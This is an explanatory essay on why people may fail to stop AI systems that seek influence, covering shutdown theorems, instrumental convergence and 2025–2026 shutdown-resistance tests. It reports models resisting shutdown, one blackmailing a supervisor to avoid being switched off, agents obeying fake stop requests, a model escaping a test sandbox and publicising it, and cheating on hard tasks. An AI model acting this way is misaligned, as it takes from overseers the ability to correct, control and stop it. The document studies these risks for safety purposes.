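# Why it is hard for people to intervene in AI systems that skilfully seek influence, and how the ability could be kept

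## What it takes to intervene in an AI system, and what seeking influence means

An intervention in an AI system is any deliberate human act that corrects, restricts, pauses or ends what the system is doing. A stop is an intervention that halts a running system, wholly or in part. Most interventions are routine, such as when an engineer withdraws a faulty update or a bank blocks a program that has begun to make odd payments. They become difficult when the system has gained influence over the people, money, organisations or computers needed to intervene. Influence-seeking is behaviour that increases a system's ability to affect later events, whether as a goal in itself or as a means to another goal. The definition does not require the system to be conscious or to intend harm.

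An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, its weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over and over so that the model's outputs score better on some objective. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. It takes far less computing power than training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. To act inside a company's systems, an agent needs credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that let it use accounts and services.

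"Switching the AI off" can mean several things. Stopping one running copy leaves the weights in place, so the model can be started again. Cancelling an agent's credentials shuts it out of the accounts they gave access to but leaves the model running. Deleting the weights doesn't affect copies that someone else holds.

### The steps of an intervention

In many settings, people can stop an AI system by switching it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study of how safeguards fail, accepts this for a model running on known machines. But it points out that relying on shutdown assumes that people can identify the dangerous activity in time, that they can reach the components involved, and that interrupting the activity will not create a greater hazard. The study divides an intervention into four stages: detect, understand, decide and intervene. A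 finer division is more useful here because willingness and legal authority can fail separately, and because a successful stop can later be reversed.

Suppose a food wholesaler gives an AI agent the job of ordering stock, with a budget, an email account and credentials for the warehouse system. Over some weeks, the agent moves contracts to suppliers that take orders only through the agent, so that a growing share of the firm's trade passes through it. To intervene, the firm has to complete six steps.

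1. Someone notices. This is the work of an overseer, a person whose job is to watch an AI system and intervene when needed. The overseer has to see that the pattern of contracts has changed.
2. Someone judges what the change means. The new suppliers may simply be cheaper. A firm can agree in advance on a trigger, the evidence that is enough to justify a stop, so that the argument does not start from nothing.
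3. Someone is willing to act. Stopping the agent means late deliveries and a quarrel with whoever bought it. A fallback, which is a way of keeping an essential service going without the stopped system, makes this easier.
4. That person has the authority, or can quickly find someone who has. A warehouse manager may have no right to suspend a system that head office runs.
5. The stop reaches the system, which means every place where the agent runs and every account it can use.
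6. The system stays stopped. A colleague with orders to fill may restart it, or a forgotten copy may carry on.

The intervention fails if any one step fails. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about the human reviewer "in the loop", who needs useful evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in and a way to change what happens next. Without these, approval is largely a formality. The steps need not happen in strict order, though. Sienicki and Sienicki note that they can overlap, and that automatic limits can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause. For example, a cap on the agent's daily spending protects the wholesaler even if nobody has noticed a problem.

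How easily people can intervene also depends on the system's disposition. A corrigible system is disposed to accept correction and shutdown by the people entitled to order them. This makes the last two steps much easier for its operators, although someone still has to see the problem and give the order. Shutdown resistance, by contrast, is behaviour by an AI system that prevents or delays its being stopped.

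### How training could favour influence

The second part of *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, gives a widely read account of how influence-seeking might arise. In Christiano's account, AI is already in broad use and the problem arises from how training works, in contrast to the stock image of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise.

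Training searches through a vast number of possible patterns of behaviour, which Christiano calls policies, and refines those that score well on the objective. Suppose the search reaches policies sophisticated enough to capture how the world works, including the fact that good scores lead to deployment and trust. A policy aimed at gaining influence would then score well, as would one aimed at the developers' intended goal. Doing well in training is a good way to gain influence, so developers could not tell the two policies apart by score alone.

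Christiano did not claim to know how often the search would find influence-seeking policies. He worried because a wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He was reassured because training changes policies gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour early, when influence-seeking would still be too crude to earn good scores. But he thought this protection might not last. If a system is sophisticated enough but still grasps the intended goal imperfectly, a small increase in influence-seeking improves its score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal. He concluded that influence-seeking was very plausible by default, and that it might, though less probably, appear almost every time even against a concerted effort to prevent it. The essay reports no experiments, and people disagree about whether AI systems tend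 this way.

On this account, influence-seeking behaviour could look helpful for a long time. Early on, the easiest way to gain influence is to be useful and look harmless, for example by providing services that earn money, or by giving sensible advice and so being consulted more widely. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming so becomes the best way to get more of it. A good record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since policies that seek influence and policies that don't would both produce one.

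AI systems that seek influence become harder to correct as they spread. Christiano argued that suppressing influence-seeking depends on understanding something the influence-seeker does not. When AI systems out-think their human overseers, the overseers must automate the suppression, but the automated suppressors are trained in a similar way and are subject to the same pressure to seek influence. A more complex economy also offers more ways to gain influence. People may put off expensive precautions until they have had a clear warning, and if they are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would provide that warning.

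In this story, society eventually reaches a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Systems that seek influence then no longer gain by behaving well. Christiano expected the failures to begin in a period of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, with one failure setting off the next. He also described a quiet version, in which leaders keep their nominal authority but discover that the automated institutions under them no longer follow their orders. Their attempt to fix this depends on the same institutions. In terms of the six steps, the leaders still have authority, but their orders do not reach the system.

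Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, objected in the comments that this way of writing leads readers to believe the scenario contains no robot armies, when its end state is AI control of military force that humanity cannot overcome. His evidence was that a Vox article on the essay took "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. Shulman read the argument as one about selection, in which systems that tend to increase their power and numbers will do so unless someone weeds them out, much as living things do.

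In his replies, Christiano agreed that Vox had misread him, that "influence" probably gives people the wrong idea, and that his phrase about "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He had thought of control of the military as a central example. He still preferred "influence" to "power" because it is more specific and less likely to start a debate about definitions. He also resisted making armies the focus. He argued that failure should come soon after it becomes possible, and so before any machine army could beat a united humanity, and that dwelling on a clean war would make unity look like a solution instead of a stopgap. Shulman answered that AI ends up holding the means of coercion by either route, and that readers should be told so.

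Christiano and Shulman disagreed less than their exchange first suggests, and mostly over which part of the story to stress. Neither treated the outcome as settled. Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Shulman's point is more useful for understanding intervention, because when a stop is contested, it ultimately depends on whether someone can enter a building and cut the power.

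### Forms of influence, and what skill adds

How easily humans can take back an AI system's influence depends on whether it is over computers, money, organisations or people. Influence over computers consists of access to machines, data and accounts, which an administrator can cancel in minutes if they know which credentials exist. A bank can freeze a budget almost as fast, but that does not reverse earlier purchases. Influence over an organisation comes from having a role in its procedures. If a wholesaler's invoices, forecasts and delivery slots all pass through an AI agent, removing the agent means redesigning how the firm works. Influence over people consists of trust, habit or attachment, which nobody can revoke by order.

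An agent can also turn one form of influence into another, for example by using money to rent computers or a manager's trust to gain new credentials. A list of its formal powers will therefore understate its reach. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about authority, noting that a system may have more technical access than its authorisation allows, or may sway the person who has the right to decide.

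An AI system that seeks influence without skill is mostly a nuisance, because it asks for too much, too openly, and someone turns it down. A skilled system gains influence by routes that look legitimate, such as producing a better forecast or making a reasonable request for wider access, and many of these are legitimate taken singly. Its overseer therefore sees what the overseer of an excellent product would see. It also chooses its moment, since a request that would be reviewed carefully in a quiet month may pass unread in a crisis. And it can make itself expensive to stop before anyone wants to stop it. By the time a wholesaler has doubts about its agent, for example, its old suppliers may be gone, along with the staff who knew them. The firm still has the legal right to switch the agent off but can no longer afford to do so.

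The aim need not come from the system. A person could instruct an AI system to gain influence, and correcting the problem would still take the same six steps.

### The timing condition

Each step takes time, and an intervention that comes too late fails as surely as one that never comes. Measure everything from the moment the harmful activity begins. Let *N* be the time until someone notices, *D* the further time to decide, *A* the time to act, and *H* the time until people can no longer undo the harm. The intervention succeeds only if

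*N* + *D* + *A* < *H*.

Deciding covers the middle steps: judging the evidence, becoming willing to act and finding someone with authority. Acting covers reaching the system and making sure it stays stopped.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wholesaler needs 6 hours to notice, 12 to decide and 4 to act, and that the harm becomes permanent after 48. The total is 22 hours, which leaves 26 to spare. Now suppose the agent is skilled. Its actions look like ordinary business, so noticing takes 20 hours. The managers trust it and dread the disruption, so deciding takes 24. It has prepared the way and acts when the firm is already short of stock, so the harm becomes permanent after 30 hours.

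| Case | Notice | Decide | Act | Total | Harm permanent after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled system | 6 | 12 | 4 | 22 | 48 | 26 hours to spare |
| Slower noticing only | 20 | 12 | 4 | 36 | 48 | 12 hours to spare |
| Slower decision only | 6 | 24 | 4 | 34 | 48 | 14 hours to spare |
| Earlier harm only | 6 | 12 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 8 hours to spare |
| Slower noticing and decision | 20 | 24 | 4 | 48 | 48 | Just too late |
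| All three | 20 | 24 | 4 | 48 | 30 | 18 hours too late |

The firm can still intervene with hours to spare if only one of these changes occurs, but any two together make it too late. It misses the deadline by 6 hours if it notices more slowly and the harm comes earlier, and by 4 hours if it decides more slowly and the harm comes earlier. A firm that tests its defences against one difficulty at a time would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

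Nobody knows *H* beforehand, which is a reason to keep a wide margin. Harm is also rarely all-or-nothing, so a late stop can still prevent further damage even though it doesn't undo the earlier damage. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower version of the same race, which they call control lag, in which developers change a deployed system faster than anyone can assess the changes and adapt the safeguards. They point out that the lag alone does not prove that control has failed, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, and a developer can postpone deployment until the safeguards are ready.

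### Where capability stands

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest assessment of how much of this present systems can do. It was written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require three things together: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. The chapter on loss of control covers systems that actively undermine control, not the gradual loss of human influence through over-reliance.

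The capabilities they list include planning and acting autonomously, deceiving, persuading, recognising tests, evading oversight, and making and maintaining copies. In February 2026 they found early signs of these, but at levels too low to enable loss of control, and concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of it. Models had undermined simulated oversight in laboratories, but they typically failed in basic ways or got caught. Agents lost track of long tasks, although the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves to new machines. Experts disagreed sharply about the future. Some considered human extinction plausible, while others expected that AI systems would never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour.

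Part of that assessment is now out of date. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models built by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into real systems while under security testing, mostly by simple methods. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a later, much harder test of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. In April the institute, a British government body, had reported the first success by any model on a small and weakly defended network.

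GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours on the test and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The February finding that agents fail at sustained work therefore no longer holds for this kind of task. The test also supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" in cybersecurity. One way a model can meet OpenAI's threshold for that rating is to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

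Some conditions favoured the models. The institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions that the public can use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was watching and responding, that a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, and that the network was smaller than most corporate ones. However, the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling".

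Of the capabilities on the February list, the test provides strong evidence on autonomous planning and the technical side of gaining access. It does not measure persuasion, self-copying or the evasion of live defenders. It also provides no evidence on propensity, because the testers set the models' goal.

It does provide a measured time for the timing condition. Overseers would need to catch an event like a network break-in, though it is not yet irreversible harm. In the worked example, the unskilled case allowed 6 hours to notice and 12 more to decide. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra would have ended while the managers were still deciding, and the fastest, at 5 hours and 18 minutes, would have ended before anyone had noticed.

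## Why an AI system might resist being stopped, and what tests have found

An AI system can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death, because continuing to run helps it pursue almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in a 2008 paper on "basic AI drives". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised it as "instrumental convergence", the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the best-known version, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine sent for coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way. If it is intelligent enough to work this out, it has a reason to disable its off-switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

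Words such as "goal" and "prefer" here mean that a system acts as if it has goals and preferences. Fairly simple programs can behave this way. Conitzer cites a study in which game-playing agents trained to seek novelty avoided dying. Death only sent them back to the start of the game, but the start had become too familiar to offer much novelty.

*Loss of control*, a guide by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists two further aims of the same kind: protecting one's present goals from change, and gaining resources and capabilities. The first would give a system a reason to resist being corrected as well as being stopped. According to the guide, such aims would arise mainly in systems with broad, long-term goals, though the line between those goals and narrow tasks is blurry.

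In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) gives the argument a mathematical form. Tarsney assumes nothing about what an agent wants, so its goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over any other. The agent then chooses whatever has the best expected result. One position gives it more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. A destroyed agent has only one set of probabilities available, the one that follows from its doing nothing. A surviving agent could normally get the same result by choosing to do nothing, and it has other choices as well. Survival therefore gives the agent more power, and an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than destruction. The agent may also accept some loss or risk to survive. The argument is weaker for a temporary pause, because the agent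 later gets its options back.

### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard.

The first concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Each choice changes only the probability of a press. The theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions:

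- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- It looks at least one step ahead and takes its own later choices into account.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button. It may still care whether the button gets pressed.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
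- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

Such an agent will reliably try to stop the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and to get it pressed if it prefers the outcome of shutting down. Either kind of interference takes control of the button away from people. In an invented example, an agent rates staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. The chance of a press is 50% if it does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent one and 90% if it tries to cause one. Trying to prevent a press is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, against 7 for doing nothing and 4.6 for trying to cause one. If the ratings are swapped, trying to cause a press has the highest value. Thornley's proof doesn't need numerical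 ratings, so it covers more agents than this example.

This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem suggests that a useful agent will seldom lack one. The theorem keeps the first and fifth conditions and adds completeness, which means that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or is exactly indifferent between them. If such an agent is indifferent between X and Y and prefers Z to X, it must also prefer Z to Y.

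Thornley gives the example of an agent whose job is to discover facts. It may have a short run or a long run before shutdown, and it may discover from 0 to 5 facts in either. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer within runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4, it must prefer a long run with 5 facts to that short run, and that short run to a long run with 3. The agent can therefore be indifferent between any given short run and at most one long run. There are 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them, so in at least 30 it has a preference about when it shuts down. The more finely an agent distinguishes between better and worse results, the more often it will have something to gain by affecting the shutdown button.

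Interfering with the button usually takes time and computing power, which might deter an agent. The third theorem concerns how much an agent will sacrifice to interfere. It again assumes completeness, transitivity and preferences that don't depend on the other options. It also assumes that the agent judges a run only by how far it achieves its goal at each step and when shutdown comes. The last factor is the agent's patience, its willingness to accept less now for more later.

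Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent to an extra step in which it discovers nothing. It then ranks three possible runs as follows.

1. It prefers a run with no facts at the first step, 101 at the second and then shutdown to a run with 50 facts, then none, then shutdown. This is ordinary patience.
2. It is indifferent between that second run and one with 50 facts followed immediately by shutdown.
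3. By transitivity, it prefers the run with 101 facts at the second step to the run with 50 facts and immediate shutdown.

The agent will therefore give up all 50 facts at the first step if doing so prevents shutdown at the second. An agent that didn't discount the future at all would give up as many as 100. The theorem shows that for every such trade an agent is willing to make, it will give something up to prevent a press or to cause one, and that a more patient agent will give up more. Patience also helps make an agent useful, since long projects require early effort for later results. Developers could train impatient agents, but Thornley points out that even a minimally patient agent will sometimes give something up to affect the button. Developers would therefore have to ensure that interfering always required a greater sacrifice than the agent was willing to make.

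The obvious remedy is to train the agent to dislike tampering, so that the third condition of the first theorem no longer holds, but Thornley doubts that this can give much assurance. An agent could keep people from pressing a button in many ways, including misleading arguments, promises and threats, and training against some of these may teach it to avoid only those. The dislike may also be too weak, and could hold throughout training but give way when the agent meets an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal. Nobody yet understands these systems well enough to rule out either failure.

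The theorems show that developers can be sure an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button only if they are sure it violates at least one of the conditions. They don't show that any particular system will resist. Thornley found no condition that a useful agent could clearly be trained to violate in a way that would clearly help, although he was exploring whether violating completeness might work.

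### What the sceptics dispute

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that much follows from this. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone arguing that AI will cause a catastrophe has to show that AI systems will want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

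The main attempts to fill this gap mathematically build on a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which counts how many goals favour each outcome. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is "off", and each state carries a different reward. Across all the possible ways to assign those rewards to the states, "off" has the highest reward in only a quarter. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind, and concluded that most reward functions favour keeping options open and hence avoiding shutdown.

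Thorstad replies by imagining that the single "off" state is replaced with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can do things like count sheep but from which it can never return. By the same counting, most agents would now enter the network. If that prediction is sound, adding such a network would be an easy fix for the danger. If it is unsound, because a sensible agent would see that the network is much like being off, then counting states is weak evidence of what real agents will do. An agent acts on the values it has, and the shuffled versions of those values matter only if its training could easily have produced them.

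This is a strong objection to any argument that rests on counting alone, but it does not show that AI systems will have the values that restrain Thorstad from robbing banks. Part of his case is that language models understand morality quite well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to give people tumours to speed up research. But a model's answer to a moral dilemma is weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task.

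Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that Thornley's first theorem covers only the preferences an agent has before anyone asks it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting thing in its mouth than not, but drops it when told to. A request to stop can change an agent's preferences in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, so the agent may come to prefer shutdown. And an agent that cares about human wishes will dislike tampering with a shutdown button after someone has asked it to stop, so it no longer meets the theorem's condition that the agent be indifferent to tampering.

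The reply works for agents that give real weight to what people want. Thorstad also limits his claim to requests made to avert an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparable permanent loss), where only an extremely indifferent agent would ignore an emphatic warning. Most requests to stop involve much lower stakes. When a wholesaler suspends its purchasing agent over some odd contracts, the request carries no such warning, and an agent that is confident in its contracts may conclude that the manager is mistaken. In Thorstad's version, the agent decides how to respond after a person makes the request, but an agent skilled at gaining influence would have acted earlier to affect whether anyone made the request at all.

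Tarsney defends part of the original argument but finds a limit to it. Real choices usually open some options and close others, so nobody can say which choice gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the other nine sharing the rest equally. An agent that finds only one outcome bad will take the first option to avoid that outcome with certainty. An agent that wants only one outcome will take the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

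This result weakens general predictions of power-seeking more than it weakens predictions about shutdown. Permanent shutdown closes almost every option, so it is one of the few cases where the ranking is fairly clear. Even then, the drawbacks of resisting can make it the worse choice. Tarsney expects the prediction to be most useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and of little use in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and rivals are strong.

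### Tests on models from 2025

Thorstad does not expect sceptics to deny that some existing systems resist shutdown in some situations. The most comprehensive test he knew of in June 2026 was by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would switch the model off. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

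Resistance rates depended heavily on the instructions. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instructions made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% only when they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

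One reading is that the models were confused. They had been told to finish a set of problems and had no reason to see the shutdown as more than an obstacle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this by explaining to three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they were to shut down because a more capable system would replace them. The second result is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation, since a system that valued its own survival should have resisted harder once it learned it would be wiped.

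Schlatter and colleagues concluded more cautiously from their results that resistance can arise in some leading systems and be difficult to remove. Confusion alone does not easily explain Grok 4's 67% resistance rate, which came after an instruction written to remove the ambiguity. Thorstad objects that this was a single study of a single harmless task, and that the problem lay largely with one model out of thirteen. However, the problem was limited largely to one model only when the prompt asked for compliance. Without that request, three models from two companies resisted about nine times in ten. Even if confusion is the cause, that is only partly reassuring for an operator, because people who need to stop a system in a hurry may not find the wording that works.

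In the other well-known result from 2025, the model acted against a person instead of a switch. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Because the scenario supplied both the motive and the means, the result cannot be used to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use. But it shows that a model can resist by trying to change a person's decision to stop it, which no improvement to the switch would prevent.

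### Tests on models from 2026

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested seven newer models without inventing a dramatic scenario. They cut off a recording of an AI agent at work, inserted a request to stop and observed what the model did next. The recordings came from two standard sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (hard jobs on a computer's command line), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each source, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models.

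A message telling an agent to stop may come from its operator or from an attacker, and an agent that obeys everyone is easy to sabotage. Earlier tests had left this ambiguity open, so the researchers let the models ask for a check of the request's digital signature before deciding. A model failed to comply if it refused, postponed the stop or carried on with the task. Overall, this happened in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

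In a smaller set of runs, with 300 responses per model on each benchmark, the request arrived as plain text with no way to verify it. The researchers also planted 32 fake stop requests per model in data that the agent read, which it should have ignored. The table gives failures to comply as percentages, and the last column gives the number of fake requests each model obeyed.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat, with check | Fake requests obeyed (of 32) |
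|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0 | 1 |

In the runs without a check, much of what looks like resistance may be doubt about who is asking. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23% of the unverified requests on Terminal-Bench and none of the verifiable ones, and it ignored all but one of the fakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped readily for its operator and almost as readily for an impostor. A low refusal rate is a poor measure of safety if anyone can halt the system. The comparison between runs with and without a check is imperfect, because those with a check also included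 instructions that named the trusted operator and defined an action for stopping.

Verification did not remove the problem entirely. In the SWE-chat sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. These cases made up fewer than 1 in 100 of all the tests on those sessions, but they are the clearest in the study because doubt about the sender cannot explain them.

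The reasons models gave for not stopping were usually that the request looked suspicious or that the task came first. On Terminal-Bench, suspicion was the most common reason, given in 38.6% of failures. Most of these were from Qwen, which seldom used the check. Putting the task first accounted for 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the dataset. In other cases, the model said it had nearly finished. Kimi treated a budget warning that told it to stop at once as a reason to hurry. Some failures look like mistakes, since in 18.5% of those on SWE-chat the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. On SWE-bench, about half the failures came with no explanation. None of the named categories is a wish to survive or gain power, though up to 17% of the responses fell into a mixed remainder. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model's stated reason does not establish the underlying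 one.

How models fail to stop matters to an overseer as much as how often they fail. On the two benchmarks, most of the models that failed to stop kept issuing commands without refusing or asking for a delay. In the runs without a check, 77% of the failures were silent in this way. An alarm triggered only by an explicit refusal would miss most of them.

The failure rate also varied with the wording of the request. On SWE-chat, a bare "Stop now, please" with an instruction not to continue failed most often, 2.7% of the time across all models and 18.2% for Qwen. Requests saying that the task had been cancelled failed least often, 0.3% of the time. Giving a reason does not seem to explain the difference, because requests citing an emergency elsewhere in the company failed 2.4% of the time.

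Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. These judges gave transcripts from the two benchmarks scores of about 0.95 and 0.98. They gave the SWE-chat transcripts 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore the better guide to ordinary coding work, but they cover only software tasks, and only models that received their goals in the instructions. The seven models tested do not include GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that broke into the British government's hardest test network.

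### Whether training makes resistance more likely

Training shapes how a system behaves in the situations it meets during training, and its behaviour elsewhere depends on what it has learned from them. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved a theorem about the worst case. They assumed that the system is equally likely to learn any goal that would perform equally well in training. They then considered an unfamiliar situation where the system can either shut down or move to states that it can keep returning to. If the system gives enough weight to future rewards, then for any goal that favours shutdown, swapping two of the goal's rewards produces one that favours carrying on and would have done just as well in training. As the number of states it can keep returning to increases, the share of goals that favour shutdown approaches zero.

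Thorstad disputes the assumption. He argues that language models learn general ideas such as theft and apply them to new cases, just as someone who has learned not to steal goats does not need separate lessons about stealing albino snakes. He accepts the more modest worry that current training may include too little practice with shutdown requests.

The 2026 tests partly support both sides. Most models stopped nearly every time in settings not designed to test shutdown, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that behaviour outside training is unpredictable. But the habit transferred unevenly, with Qwen failing to comply in under 1% of tests on one benchmark and nearly 12% on the other. This is the kind of inconsistency Thornley feared, though some of the gap may come from differences in interface and scoring, which the researchers did not separate from the effect of the tasks.

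A related worry is that training AI systems to get results also rewards them for getting past obstacles. A system that has learned to do this may treat a request to stop as one more obstacle. According to 80,000 Hours, the evaluation organisation METR found in May 2026 that AI systems in test environments were more likely to cheat on harder tasks. This finding is about cheating, and does not show that the systems had any goal beyond a good score.

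### Unfinished work and the pursuit of influence

An agent that ignores a stop command to finish a repair would resist only until the repair is done. An agent that seeks influence more broadly would have reason to keep resisting after the task ended. It would also try to gain access it did not need for the task, and do so across different tasks. By these signs, most of the behaviour in the tests looks like reckless or confused pursuit of a task. The blackmail scenario is harder to classify because the model was defending its continued operation rather than a particular piece of work.

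Incidents outside the shutdown tests mostly fit the same pattern. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, independent investigators judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand the program that scored them. 80,000 Hours describes an odder case. During development, Anthropic instructed its Mythos Preview model to escape a restricted environment as a test. The model succeeded, then published details of its success on several public websites without being asked. That went well beyond the task, but it is not obvious what influence the model stood to gain.

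METR also noted in its May 2026 report that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of a system trying to undermine human control or seek long-term power, although some of the companies watch for this. The lack of such reports is evidence that this behaviour is not yet common, but it is weaker evidence about capable systems that would have reason to hide it. 80,000 Hours warns that the signs may become harder to detect as systems improve.

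An agent's motive for resisting may make little difference at first to the person who has to order a stop, because an agent determined to finish deleting the wrong database does the same damage whatever it wants. The motive matters more when choosing a remedy. Clearer instructions, a way to verify requests and more practice in training should all help with a system that is confused or too attached to its task. But a system seeking influence could learn to pass all of these tests by stopping when asked, while working to make sure that nobody asks. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant.

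## Designing AI systems that accept being stopped

A good design has to cover more than how an agent responds to a stop order, because the agent can also work to prevent the order from being given. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out four requirements for a corrigible agent. It must tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve people's ability to correct it, even when it rewrites itself or builds other systems.

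Thornley doubted that training an agent to dislike tampering would give much assurance. Soares and colleagues similarly objected to penalties for deception and tampering, because they leave the agent's motive to deceive and tamper in place. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. Most proposed designs are meant to remove the motive instead.

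### Deferring out of uncertainty

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes an agent that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot tries to maximise the outcome's value to the person, but only the person knows that value.

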